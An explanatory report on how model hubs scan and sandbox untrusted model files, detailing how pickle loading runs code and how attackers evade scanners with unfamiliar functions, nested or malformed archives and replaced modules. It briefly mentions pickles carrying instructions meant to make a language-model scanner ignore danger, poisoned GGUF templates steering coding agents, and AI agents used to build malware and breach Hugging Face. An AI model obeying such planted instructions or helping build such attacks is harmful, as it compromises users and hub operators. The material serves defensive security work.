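# Isolated scanning and conversion of untrusted model files on model hubs

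## Why can opening a model file run code?

A model hub is a public website where people upload and download trained machine-learning models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest hub, Hugging Face, has more than 1.8 million models; ModelScope and Kaggle are smaller. Anyone can upload, and some common file formats can run code on the computer that opens them. Hub operators therefore scan uploads for malicious content and convert models into formats that hold no code. Part of that work requires opening the file, which operators do inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change and contact. Opening the file may run a stranger's program, and if the sandbox is badly placed, that program can give an attacker a way into the hub.

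### What a model file holds

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Programs store these numbers, often billions of them, in tensors, which are arrays with one or more dimensions. A model file may also hold the model's structure (its layers and how they connect) and the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights, so that training can resume later. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) lists all of these as possible contents of a saved model. Settings such as the vocabulary size are often in a small text file next to the weights.

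Saving a model to disk requires serializing it, which means turning the objects in a program's memory into a string of bytes. Deserializing the file rebuilds those objects in memory, and nobody can use a downloaded model without doing this.

Formats differ in what they require of the loader, the software that rebuilds the model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes data-based formats, which hold values that the loader puts in place by fixed rules, from code-based formats, which hold instructions that the loader carries out. The person who wrote a code-based file can therefore influence what the loading computer does.

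### How pickle works

Pickle, Python's built-in storage format, saves objects as instructions that run when the file is loaded. It spread widely because it can save almost any Python object in one line of code and Python is the main language of machine learning. Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found pickle files in about 44.9% of them. Repositories that offered models only in pickle format were downloaded more than 400 million times a month.

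*"Executable documentation" for the pickle module*, a set of comments in Python's source code, describes a pickle as a program for a very simple virtual machine. The program is a sequence of instructions, or opcodes, that the loader executes once each, from first to last. Most instructions add objects to the top of a pile, called the stack, or remove them from it. The loader also has a memo, a numbered store for objects that the program will need again. When the loader reaches the STOP instruction, the object on top of the stack is the finished object.

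Loading a pickle is harmless when it contains only plain values. The documentation of Python's *pickletools*, a module for examining pickles, lists the program for the pair (1, 2). Apart from a version number and a memo entry, the program pushes 1, pushes 2, joins them into a pair and stops.

Pickle has opcodes for numbers, text and lists, but none for a date or for a class that a library defines. For these it stores a recipe: the name of a function (or of a class, which Python calls in the same way) and the arguments to call it with. Classes can supply their own recipe through a method named `__reduce__`. The table below traces the loading of an ordinary object, the exact decimal number 2.50, which Python represents with the class `Decimal`. It leaves out the version number and the memo entries.

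| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the names `decimal` and `Decimal` | Imports the module `decimal` and pushes its class `Decimal` | the class |
| BINUNICODE, with the text "2.50" | Pushes the text | the class, the text |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a set of arguments with one member | the class, the arguments |
| REDUCE | Takes both off, calls the class with the arguments, pushes the result | the number 2.50 |
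| STOP | Returns the top object | empty |

The same sequence can call functions other than `Decimal`. GLOBAL contains the name of a module and a name within it, and the loader looks up whatever they refer to. REDUCE calls whatever it finds on the stack. According to the documentation of Python's *pickle*, the loader will by default import any class or function named in the data. A normal Python installation includes functions that delete files, open network connections and start other programs. If a file names one of those instead of `Decimal`, the loader calls it in the same way, with all the permissions of the user or server process that opened the file.

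The victim may not notice that code has run. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, an early guide for users of its hub, demonstrates a doctored pickle that runs an added command and then returns the expected data.

Two of pickle's limits are weak safeguards. The pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, according to the source comments, but a pickle program can call Python functions that provide them. Pickle also stores functions only by name, so a file cannot carry the body of a new function. However, a pickle can hold any text, and Python has built-in functions that execute text as code.

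REDUCE is only one of several ways a pickle can run code, so a defender who looked for it alone would miss the others. The BUILD opcode finishes an object by calling the object's own method for restoring its state. The INST, OBJ, NEWOBJ and NEWOBJ_EX opcodes create instances of a class. Importing a module can also execute code, before the pickle has called anything from it.

In Python 2.2 and earlier, REDUCE called a function only if its author had marked it as safe for unpickling. The developers removed this check in version 2.3, explaining in comments that nobody had done a security analysis thorough enough to guarantee safety and that they saw no use for untrusted pickles that would justify doing one. The manual now includes the warning "Only unpickle data you trust." Programmers can still replace the function that looks up names, and restricted loaders do this to permit only the functions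 on an allowlist.

### Inside a PyTorch file

PyTorch is the most widely used framework for building models, and its files usually end in `.pt` or `.pth`. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the standard save command has since version 1.6 produced an uncompressed zip archive with these entries:

- `data.pkl`, a pickle of the saved object with the bulk numbers left out;
- `data/0`, `data/1` and so on, each holding one block of raw numbers, which PyTorch calls a storage;
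- `byteorder` and `version`, two short entries that help the loader read the rest.

PyTorch recommends saving a "state dict", a dictionary that maps each tensor's name to the tensor. Its documentation gives the example of a model with two layers, the first turning four numbers into two and the second turning two into one. Each layer has a tensor of weights and a tensor of biases (constants that the layer adds). The first layer has eight weights and two biases, and the second has two weights and one bias. In the saved file, `data.pkl` holds the four tensors' names, shapes and references to the storages, and the `data/` entries hold the thirteen numbers. PyTorch separates them partly because two tensors may be different views of the same numbers, and it can then write the shared storage only once.

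Nearly all of a large PyTorch file is therefore inert. The risk lies in `data.pkl`, which a loader cannot skip because it gives the blocks of numbers their names and shapes. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has read this entry with a restricted loader by default, but plenty of software still turns that protection off or uses ordinary pickle.

A model file's name does not reliably show what the file contains. Ali and Case (2026) note in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* that a file ending in `.bin` may be a zip archive containing a pickle, a bare pickle, or an archive in TorchScript, another PyTorch format that can carry code. A tool has to inspect the first bytes to find out.

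### Inside a safetensors file

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle that can hold tensors but no executable code. The specification in Hugging Face's *safetensors* fits on half a page. The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, N, and the next N bytes hold a header written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The rest of the file is one continuous buffer of raw numbers.

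The same page has a sample program that saves two tensors, `weight1` and `weight2`, each with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. At PyTorch's default precision every number takes 4 bytes, so each tensor takes 1,024 × 1,024 × 4 = 4,194,304 bytes. The header then looks like this:

```
{"weight1": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [1024, 1024],
             "data_offsets": [0, 4194304]},
 "weight2": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [1024, 1024],
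             "data_offsets": [4194304, 8388608]}}
```

"F32" stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers. The two offsets are the position where a tensor begins and the position just after it ends, counted from the start of the buffer. To load `weight2`, a program copies the second half of the buffer and treats it as a 1,024 by 1,024 grid. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows an entry in the same format from the header of GPT-2, an early language model, with shape 768 and offsets 223,154,176 to 223,157,248. The difference is 3,072 bytes, which is 768 numbers of 4 bytes each. Because the header comes first and includes its own length, the hub can list a model's tensors after fetching a few kilobytes, without downloading the weights.

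No field in the header names a function, and the loader has no step that would call one. The remaining risks are those of any file reader, that a malformed file triggers a bug or that two readers interpret the same file differently. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the library in March 2023. Its report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), listed ten findings, three of medium severity and none of high. The most notable was that the library did not check for extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a second file to make a polyglot, a file valid in two formats at once, which two programs might load as two different models. The specification now requires every byte of the buffer to belong to a tensor. It also caps the header at 100 megabytes so that a huge one cannot exhaust the reader's memory.

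The drawback of this simplicity is that a safetensors file does not describe how the model computes, so the program that loads it must already know the model's structure or get it from elsewhere. Many in the field have nevertheless adopted the format. By April 2026, it was the default for distributing models on Hugging Face's hub, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

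### Other formats

Keras, a library for building neural networks, used to save whole models as HDF5 files (ending in `.h5`). These files can include a "Lambda layer", which holds pickled Python code. Keras's `safe_mode` setting is meant to block such code, but *CVE-2025-9905* (2025), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that the setting had no effect on `.h5` files. OSV's advisory *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* states that Keras did not check these files for unsafe code at all. In the newer `.keras` format, embedded code runs only if the user switches `safe_mode` off.

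SavedModel, the main format of Google's TensorFlow framework, stores a graph of operations that TensorFlow executes. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* calls it inherently more secure than pickle because it does not directly run arbitrary Python. It can still be dangerous, because some of TensorFlow's own operations read and write files. Ali and Case cite work in which attackers used such operations to leak files and gain shell access. TensorFlow's security policy advises users to assume that loading an untrusted SavedModel amounts to running arbitrary code, and a hub that accepts uploads from strangers has good reason to follow that advice.

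ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, also stores a graph of operations, but from a more limited set. Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that both ONNX and SavedModel permit operations that could be abused in particular settings, but that nobody had yet observed a real attack through either. GGUF dates from August 2023 and is popular for running language models on personal computers. It holds weights and descriptive data, and Ali and Case class it with safetensors as a weight-only format.

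Code in a pickle file runs while the file is loading, but an operation in a graph-format file may run only when someone gives the model an input.

### Scans and sandboxes

A static scan inspects a file's contents without loading it as a model. For pickle, a program such as `pickletools` can list the opcodes without executing them. A scanner collects from this list every function and class that the file would import, then compares their names with a denylist, which blocks only the listed names, or an allowlist, which permits only the listed names. For the decimal number above, it would report a single import, `decimal.Decimal`. Static scans are quick and safe for the scanning machine, but checking only names can give the wrong result because many functions are harmless with some arguments and dangerous with others.

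A dynamic scan loads the file in a sandbox and records what it does, usually as a list of system calls. These are the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start a process or use the network. Disguising a function's name does not help an attacker evade this scan, because the scan records what the function does. However, the scan executes the attacker's code, as does a converter that reads a pickle with the ordinary loader. Both rely on the sandbox to protect the rest of the operator's machines from that code.

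Sandboxes for this work come in three main types, which differ in what separates the workload from the host machine. A container is a group of ordinary processes that can see only the files, processes and network connections the host's kernel shows them. The workload and the host share that kernel, so a flaw in it can let the workload escape. A user-space kernel is a program that intercepts the workload's system calls and handles most of them itself, so far fewer reach the host's kernel. Google's gVisor is the best-known example. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualization hardware and a small supervising program keep it apart from the host.

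## What do model hubs do with a file after it is uploaded?

A file reaches Hugging Face as part of a commit, a recorded set of changes to a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every commit triggers a scan, so the checks run again whenever the owner replaces a file. According to another version of *Malware Scanning*, visiting a repository's page also triggers a scan.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) lists five scanners that run each time someone pushes commits to the hub. A sixth check, a lookup in the malware database VirusTotal, runs when someone views the file. In the table, "parsed" means the check reads the contents as data, and "loaded" would mean it rebuilds the model and runs any code inside.

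| Check | What it examines | Parsed or loaded? |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program | Every file | Parsed |
| Pickle import scan | Every pickle, including those inside PyTorch files | Parsed |
| TruffleHog | Text that looks like a password or access token left in by mistake | Parsed |
| Guardian, from the security firm Protect AI | Files in public repositories | Probably parsed; the hub does not specify |
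| JFrog's scanner, from the software firm JFrog | Model files and any code in them | Code is parsed; the hub does not rule out loading |
| VirusTotal lookup | The file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes | Neither |

Hugging Face documents no check that loads a model and records its behaviour.

### What each check reads

ClamAV looks for patterns that match known malware. Cisco, whose security group develops ClamAV, has updated it to detect dangerous code in `.pt` and `.pkl` files. Under a partnership with Hugging Face, Cisco also provides the platform that scans every public file on the hub with the updated program. Hugging Face's guide to pickle scanning predates the update and still warns that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits.

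Hugging Face also runs its own static scan on pickle files, using Python's `pickletools` to extract their imports. It keeps lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and does not audit the Python packages behind them. When Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun uploaded test models to the hub for *ShadowPickle* (2026), the scanner marked two kinds as suspicious because they imported libraries missing from its allowlist.

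Guardian covers more formats. Hugging Face's page on Protect AI, *Third-party scanner*, mentions pickle and Keras files. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* lists modules that the firm added after the partnership began. They look for archives that can write to the file system during loading, suspicious code in Joblib files (a pickle-based format common in scikit-learn) and hidden behaviour built into the graph of a TensorFlow SavedModel. Neither page states whether Guardian loads the files it scans. Pradhan and colleagues treat ModelScan, a static scanner, as Guardian's open-source variant, which suggests that Guardian also parses files rather than loading them.

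JFrog's scanner parses the code in a model file and analyses it for malicious use, rather than only detecting that code is present, because code in model weights "is not always malicious", according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models*, the manual for a related commercial product, describes scanning pickle and H5 files before anyone loads them into memory. This also suggests parsing, although the hub's version may work differently.

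Hugging Face only compares a file's hash with VirusTotal's records and sends no file contents, according to *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (xcid and bquintero, 2025). This is much narrower than the announcement suggests when it says that VirusTotal will continuously scan all 2.2 million public repositories. The lookup can identify a known malicious file that someone has uploaded again, but not a new file or a known one with a single byte changed, because VirusTotal has no record of those hashes.

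Hugging Face does not publish how it isolates any of these steps, including whether a scanner runs in a container or a microVM, whether it has outbound network access, and which credentials it can access. Isolation matters less for a parser than for a loader because a parser does not execute the file's instructions. It still matters, though, because a malformed file can trigger a bug in the parser.

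### What the user sees

Hugging Face shows the scan result beside each file as a badge that reads "ok" or "infected". For pickle files, it also lists the imports and highlights suspicious names. If VirusTotal has a record of the file, the page links to the public report (VirusTotal, 2025). If a scan finds any file unsafe, a message warns everyone who visits the repository. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository appears as safe again.

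A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan or being scanned, which can take a few minutes, or its scan may have failed. The open-source scanner PickleScan has separate exit codes for "found nothing", "found malware" and "scan failed", according to its PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*. On the hub, however, a failed scan looks the same as a queued one, so a user who sees no badge should treat the file as unscanned. Hugging Face's documentation does not mention withholding a file until its scan finishes.

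Users can also misread the hub's "verified" badge. Siddiq and colleagues point out that it confirms an organization's identity but does not mean anyone has audited its files.

### Warning label or block?

Hugging Face's scanners produce labels, which inform people about a file but don't stop them from downloading it. A flagged file can stay on the hub, and the documentation links to a public repository that contains one as an example.

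The main argument for labels is that scanners flag far more models than attackers upload. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. The same paper cites researchers who monitored the hub for three months and found 91 malicious models. The methods and periods differ, but the gap is so wide that most flagged models were probably not attacks. Automatic blocking would have withdrawn all 51,700 and broken any program that downloads one of them.

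Many of these warnings arise because legitimate models use functions that a cautious scanner does not recognize. Pradhan and colleagues cite a test in which PyTorch's restricted loader blocked 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face for this reason. They add that some popular providers, such as the FastAI library, require users to turn off the loader's protection. JFrog, a partner of the hub, advertises that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives that the hub's other scanners produce. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, but the fact that JFrog advertises it suggests that false alarms are not rare.

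The argument for blocking unsafe files is that users can easily miss a warning. Most loading libraries fetch a model with one line of code, so a user may never open the page that carries the warning. The label is easy to overlook even on that page, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes it as a little tag next to the file. Siddiq and colleagues found unsafe coding patterns widespread on Hugging Face, even though its warnings were the most extensive of the five hubs they studied. They recommend that operators enforce limits rather than rely on passive warnings, for example by sandboxing untrusted code by default and verifying uploads more strictly.

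Hugging Face does block repositories, but in two cases from November 2026 it did so after outside researchers had found the malware. In one, JFrog's researchers discovered an account publishing models that stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that one of the repositories contained no weights and drew no warning. The attack did not need a malicious weight file because it used Python files that run when a user allows a repository's own code to run. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day.

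The second case involved GGUF, one of the weight-only formats. Its descriptive data can include a chat template, a small script that the user's software applies to every prompt. The security group malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five GGUF models whose templates could lead a user's computer, or a coding agent running on it, to start the attacker's software. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), people had downloaded the models 2,428 times by November 27, when all five were still online. Two days later, *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had blocked them.

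The download count overstates the number of victims. Two of the models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and their owner added the trigger only on November 26. Earlier copies contained the malware but nothing to start it. The trigger's late addition is a good reason to scan every commit, not just the first upload.

Organizations can use the hub's labels to block downloads themselves. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* describes a private proxy, a server through which all of a company's downloads pass, that rejects any model the hub's scan has not marked "SAFE". This rule also rejects files whose scan is still queued or has failed. Cisco sells a similar control.

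A hub could apply the same idea selectively. It could block a file that exactly matches known malware, since such a match is rarely a mistake, and only warn about an unfamiliar import, which often comes from a legitimate library. This rule would not have caught either of the November attacks on the day of upload, so a hub would still need a quick way to act on outside reports.

### Services that open the file

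Labels are meant for people who download files, but the hub's own services use those files too. Some of these services need the files' contents, so they cannot work by listing opcodes.

A format converter has to interpret the file's pickle program, which supplies the tensors' names and shapes, using either the ordinary loader or a restricted one. It also has to publish the result, so some part of the service needs permission to write to the hub. An inference service loads the whole model and runs it on the hub's servers so that people can try it out. On Hugging Face, such a service has run a model that the scanner had flagged.

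Dataset previews raise the same problem. Hugging Face's Data Studio shows a dataset's rows in the browser, so a worker has to open files that a stranger uploaded. Rows of plain text or numbers carry little risk, but some datasets have come with Python scripts that fetch or prepare the data, and a worker that ran one would be running the uploader's code. The study that found the 91 malicious models also found several poisoned scripts of this kind.

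This danger is generally called code injection, in which a server receives data from outside and ends up executing part of it. Hugging Face confirmed in July 2026 that an attacker using an AI agent had broken into its systems. *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) presents the incident as a new form of this old technique.

### How other hubs compare

Most other hubs document much less scanning than Hugging Face, and some document none.

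Kaggle, which took over Google's TensorFlow Hub in 2023, does not publicly document malware or pickle scans for user-contributed models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found that Kaggle relies mainly on standard formats and on isolating its notebooks, the environments where users run code on its servers. That isolation can contain a malicious model while it runs in a notebook, but it does not protect someone who downloads the model and opens it on a laptop.

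ModelScope lets anyone upload and has no documented scanning of its own. Siddiq and colleagues found that its warnings appear only after the download, when a user is about to run a repository's custom code. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded malicious test models to ModelScope, and it flagged none of them.

The evidence conflicts on whether OpenCSG, a hub with about 200,000 models, scans uploads for malware. Siddiq and colleagues found no mention of malware scanning in its documentation in January 2026. Later that year, Pradhan and colleagues reported that it uses a closed-source scanner called Gentel, but Gentel did not scan the repository that held their test models. OpenCSG may have introduced the scanner between the two studies, or may apply it only to some uploads. Either way, users cannot assume that a model on OpenCSG has been scanned.

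Civitai, a site known mainly for image-generation models, documents its checks as separate jobs that a program can request one at a time. *ModelClamScan* runs ClamAV on a model file, *ModelHash* computes several fingerprints of the file, and *ModelParseMetadata* extracts the JSON header from a safetensors file. All three can work on the raw bytes without loading the model. Because the jobs are separate, each could run in its own sandbox with only the access it needs, but Civitai's documentation covers only the requests and responses, not the machines that handle them.

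Maintainers of OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision software and models, review every contribution before accepting it and run no documented automated scan. Siddiq and colleagues counted 16 repositories there when Hugging Face had about 2.1 million models, so manual review could hardly work for a large open hub.

None of these hubs publishes the design of its scanning container. Kaggle comes closest, but it describes isolation for users' notebooks, not for a scanner. Outsiders therefore cannot check what a malicious file could reach if it took over a scanning or conversion worker. Most of what they know comes from researchers who broke in and from the hubs' incident reports.

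## How much can a scanner find without loading the file?

Researchers have tested several open-source scanners on thousands of files. Static scanners do well against ordinary attacks. Pradhan and colleagues ran three on 85 malicious models that earlier researchers had collected from Hugging Face. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84, and Fickling caught all 85. Most of these models relied on a built-in Python function that nearly every scanner lists as dangerous. Scanners do much worse when an attacker picks a less familiar function, packages the model in an unusual way or damages the file on purpose.

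### From file to verdict

A static scanner has to identify the file's format, unpack any archive around the pickle and read the imported names from the pickle's instructions before it can compare them with its list. The GLOBAL opcode contains the name, so the scanner can read it easily. With STACK_GLOBAL, the loader takes the name from the stack, so the scanner has to work out which earlier text would be there.

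PickleScan's PyPI page shows the scanner's output for a demonstration model. The output gives the file's address, the entry inside the archive and the name of the flagged function, which executes text as code. A summary then lists one scanned file, one infected file and one dangerous import. The output does not show what the pickle would do with the function.

### Denylists and allowlists

ModelScan mainly uses a denylist, while Trail of Bits' Fickling uses an allowlist. PickleScan combines the two and treats a name on neither list as suspicious. The choice matters most for names that nobody has reviewed, because a denylist passes them and an allowlist flags them.

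Denylists are attractive because only a few Python functions are dangerous in themselves, but many ordinary library functions call one of those few internally, and an attacker can name the outer function instead. Liu, Meng and colleagues (*The Art of Hide and Seek*, 2025) searched Python's standard library, NumPy, SymPy and pandas for such functions. They found 133 that an attacker could use and tested them against PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's own pickle scan and Protect AI's online scanner. Protect AI's scanner did best but missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all. The test is somewhat harsh on Hugging Face's scan, which lists a pickle's imports and leaves users to judge the unfamiliar ones, but few users could do so because many of the 133 names look harmless.

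Maintainers can add a function to a denylist once someone reports it, but people keep reporting new ones. *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan*, stack.watch's page on the scanner's vulnerabilities, has a June 2026 entry for dangerous functions missing from versions before 0.0.33. A September 2025 entry describes a different fault, in which versions up to 0.0.30 compared names too literally and let through some variants of a listed name. Trail of Bits argues that a complete denylist is impossible because it would have to cover virtually every Python library.

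Fickling's allowlist excludes any function that can run code, read or change an object's attributes, import further objects or start another deserialization. Its developer compiled the list from the imports in 3,000 pickle files from Hugging Face's top repositories. In the developer's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and correctly classified 99% of the safe ones. The malicious files were made by adding harmful instructions to clean models.

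An allowlist can fail too. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-14535* describes a bug in which two of Fickling's checks shared a record of what they had already reported, which disabled the allowlist. Fickling then relied on its denylist and rated files "likely safe" if they used a standard-library function missing from that list.

Pradhan and colleagues found a weakness that a better list of names would not fix. They built 1,000 malicious models of each of three kinds. The first kind used functions from little-known public packages, and the second used a function in a separate file distributed with the model. The third used a name that most allowlists include, but worked only if the victim had installed a package that replaced the trusted code behind that name. PickleScan and ModelScan detected none of the 3,000 models. PyTorch's restricted loader stopped every model of the first two kinds but only 39 of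 the 1,000 models of the third kind.

When the researchers uploaded sample files to Hugging Face, the checks by JFrog, Protect AI, ClamAV and VirusTotal flagged none of the three basic kinds. The sample with the replaced module also passed the hub's own pickle scan. GitHub, which also hosts models, has no scanner for them and raised no warning. Disguising the code with a code-hiding library made the files easier to catch, because ClamAV and Hugging Face's pickle scan both detected the library and flagged them.

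All three attacks require the victim to install a package or download an extra file. In the replaced-module attack, the model file names only a trusted function and the changed code is on the victim's computer, so no scan of the model file alone could find it. Pradhan and colleagues therefore recommend that hubs also scan repository files that specify which packages users should install.

### Files the scanner cannot read

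A complete list of dangerous functions doesn't help a scanner that never reaches the pickle. Machine-learning frameworks accept pickles in many kinds of packages, including compressed files and archives inside other archives. Liu and colleagues found 22 such routes to a pickle across five frameworks. They tested each with a function that every scanner flags as dangerous, so a miss meant that the scanner had not read the pickle properly. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22.

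Among the vendors that responded, Protect AI upgraded its scanner and paid the researchers $6,000, and the Keras developers closed one route in version 3.9.0. NVIDIA closed one route in NeMo, its toolkit for speech and language models, but postponed work on another because the fix would have made the software unusable. The developers of TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on servers, considered nested archives an intended feature.

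*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the latest versions of PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling on seven files built from the 2025 findings. None of the three scanners could scan any of the files, so the problem still existed in 2026.

A damaged file can cause a similar failure, and attackers have used this on Hugging Face. In early 2025, ReversingLabs, a security firm, found two models on the hub with hidden code that connected to a fixed internet address and gave the attacker control of the computer. The hub's scanner, PickleScan, had not flagged either model, and ReversingLabs thinks the likely reason is that both were in 7z archives instead of the usual zip. PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open 7z archives either, so a victim would have had to unpack the files another way. The firm thought the models looked more like a trial of the method than an attack on particular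 people.

The pickles inside were also broken. The malicious instructions came first, and the data became invalid soon afterwards. To test the effect, ReversingLabs wrote a pickle that only creates a small text file, then made a damaged copy. PickleScan warned about the intact version, but on the damaged copy it reported an error and no dangerous function. Python's loader also stopped with an error on the damaged copy, but only after creating the text file.

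The two programs behaved differently because PickleScan checked that the whole pickle was valid before it looked for dangerous names, whereas the loader runs each instruction as it reads it. ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken pickles.

That fix did not cover every way to stop a scanner. Later in 2025, Liu and colleagues reported nine kinds of malformed file that made a scanner stop scanning, even though the framework would still load the model. Seven of them got past all four scanners. Six of the nine problems came from Python's standard zip library, which rejects some archives that PyTorch's own zip reader accepts.

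A scanner can reduce this risk by keeping whatever it found before the error. The hub also has to treat an interrupted scan as a failed check, because a malicious file may have caused the interruption.

### Scans that end without a verdict

Accuracy figures can hide these failures because researchers often calculate them only from files that received a verdict. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) counted missing verdicts separately in *Beyond F1*. The eBay team made 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped variants of the same file into 145 families. They labelled 70 families malicious and 65 harmless, and left ten deliberately malformed families unlabelled.

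ModelScan caught 22 of the 70 malicious families. It gave no verdict on 68 of the 135 labelled families, including the other 48 malicious ones. It still scored 100% by the usual measures because it made no mistakes on the 67 families it judged.

Two other scanners, Fickling and the open-source ModelAudit, flagged all 48 of the malicious families that ModelScan had left undecided. They also flagged most of the harmless families, so this result is weak evidence for running several scanners. ModelAudit flagged all 70 malicious families and 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Fickling flagged all 110 families it judged, 50 of which were harmless, so its verdicts did not distinguish malicious families from harmless ones.

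The harmless files explain part of this result. Many were deliberately made to use pickle features that can run code, but in safe ways, and a cautious scanner flags such features by design. Lan and colleagues counted these warnings as false alarms because the files did no harm. They also caution that their synthetic files cannot show how often a scanner would fail on a real hub. Changing a malicious file's name or extension did not alter the verdict in any of the study's 15 comparisons.

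### Why false-alarm rates differ

Published false-alarm rates for PickleScan differ widely. Pradhan and colleagues ran it on 3,000 harmless models and got no false alarms. When Qin and colleagues ran it on harmless models, it flagged 177 of the 697 it could scan, or 25.4%.

Much of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the models. Pradhan and colleagues took the 3,000 most-liked text-generation models and checked that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged them. The hub itself uses PickleScan, so PickleScan was almost guaranteed to flag very few of these models. The sample in *DITTO* favoured a higher rate, with 685 pickle files for which the hub showed no valid scan result, plus all 21 files that the hub had labelled "unsafe" in the repositories under study. PickleScan flagged all 21 of the labelled files and 22.8% of the other 685.

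The studies also seem to have counted warnings differently. Qin and colleagues treated a warning about an unfamiliar import as an alarm. Pradhan and colleagues probably did not, since they recorded no PickleScan detections on models with unlisted imports, while the hub's version of PickleScan marked similar models as suspicious.

The share of files that Hugging Face flags depends heavily on whether its "caution" label counts as an alarm. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found pickle-based models in 9.3% of them. The hub had valid results for 8,859 files and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". It flagged about 0.2% of the files if only "unsafe" counts, and 34% if "caution" counts too. The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious.

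The share of safe files that Fickling flags varies even more, from 1% in Trail of Bits' own test to 94.5% in Pradhan and colleagues' and 99.6% in Qin and colleagues'. This is probably because the tests used different parts of the program. Fickling's page on PyPI describes a protection that checks imports during loading against a list of safe machine-learning functions. According to Qin and colleagues, the default list in their test allowed only a few built-in Python types, so almost any real model would have triggered a warning.

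Results also vary with the type of model. PyTorch's restricted loader rejected only 54 (1.8%) of Pradhan and colleagues' 3,000 text-generation models, compared with about 15% of the 1,496 models in the earlier test, which came from a wider range of libraries. Most of the 21 files that the hub wrongly labelled "unsafe" were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. To rebuild the model, these files use a built-in Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Attackers can use the same function to reach something dangerous.

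### Checking how a function is used

DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, tries to tell these cases apart by examining what the pickle does with each function. It first lets the framework's own loader unpack the file and find the pickle, so it does not need separate rules for every kind of packaging. DITTO then intercepts the pickle before it can run and works through its instructions on an emulated pickle machine. When an instruction would call a function outside PyTorch's allowlist, DITTO records the function, its arguments and any later use of the result instead of making the call.

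DITTO then removes the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which assesses whether the file is only rebuilding a model. For one malicious file from Hugging Face, DITTO kept two of the 258 recorded steps. These imported a function that executes text as code and ran it on text the attacker had supplied.

The researchers compared the scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The percentages in the table cover only files on which the scanner gave a verdict.

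| Scanner | Files with a verdict (of 1,051) | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files passed | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 s |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 s |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 s |

ModelScan's 8.4% is the seven malicious models that it passed as safe. Seven is 8.4% of about 83, so it apparently gave no verdict on roughly nine of the 92 models.

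DITTO's lead is large, but its developers also assembled the test set, which includes seven packaging cases that other scanners could not open and two attacks the team discovered. The result also depends on the language model. DITTO made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but when GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage.

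Using a language model also creates a new vulnerability, because a pickle can contain instructions to ignore the danger. DITTO withstood one preliminary test of this kind of attack, which is too little evidence to rely on.

Even DITTO's low false-alarm rate would create a lot of work on a large hub. If one file in 10,000 is malicious, reviewers would face about 70 false alarms for every real attack at DITTO's rate of 0.7%, and nearly 2,900 at PickleScan's 28.7%. Reviewing 70 files is feasible, especially with a short record of the suspicious steps, but reviewing 2,900 is not.

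### Attacks on the scanner itself

Even a scanner that only parses files is exposed to bugs in its parser. Many antivirus programs parse files in native code, which manages memory directly. If such a program miscalculates the space it needs, it can overwrite neighbouring memory. This often crashes the program and sometimes lets whoever made the file run code on the scanning machine.

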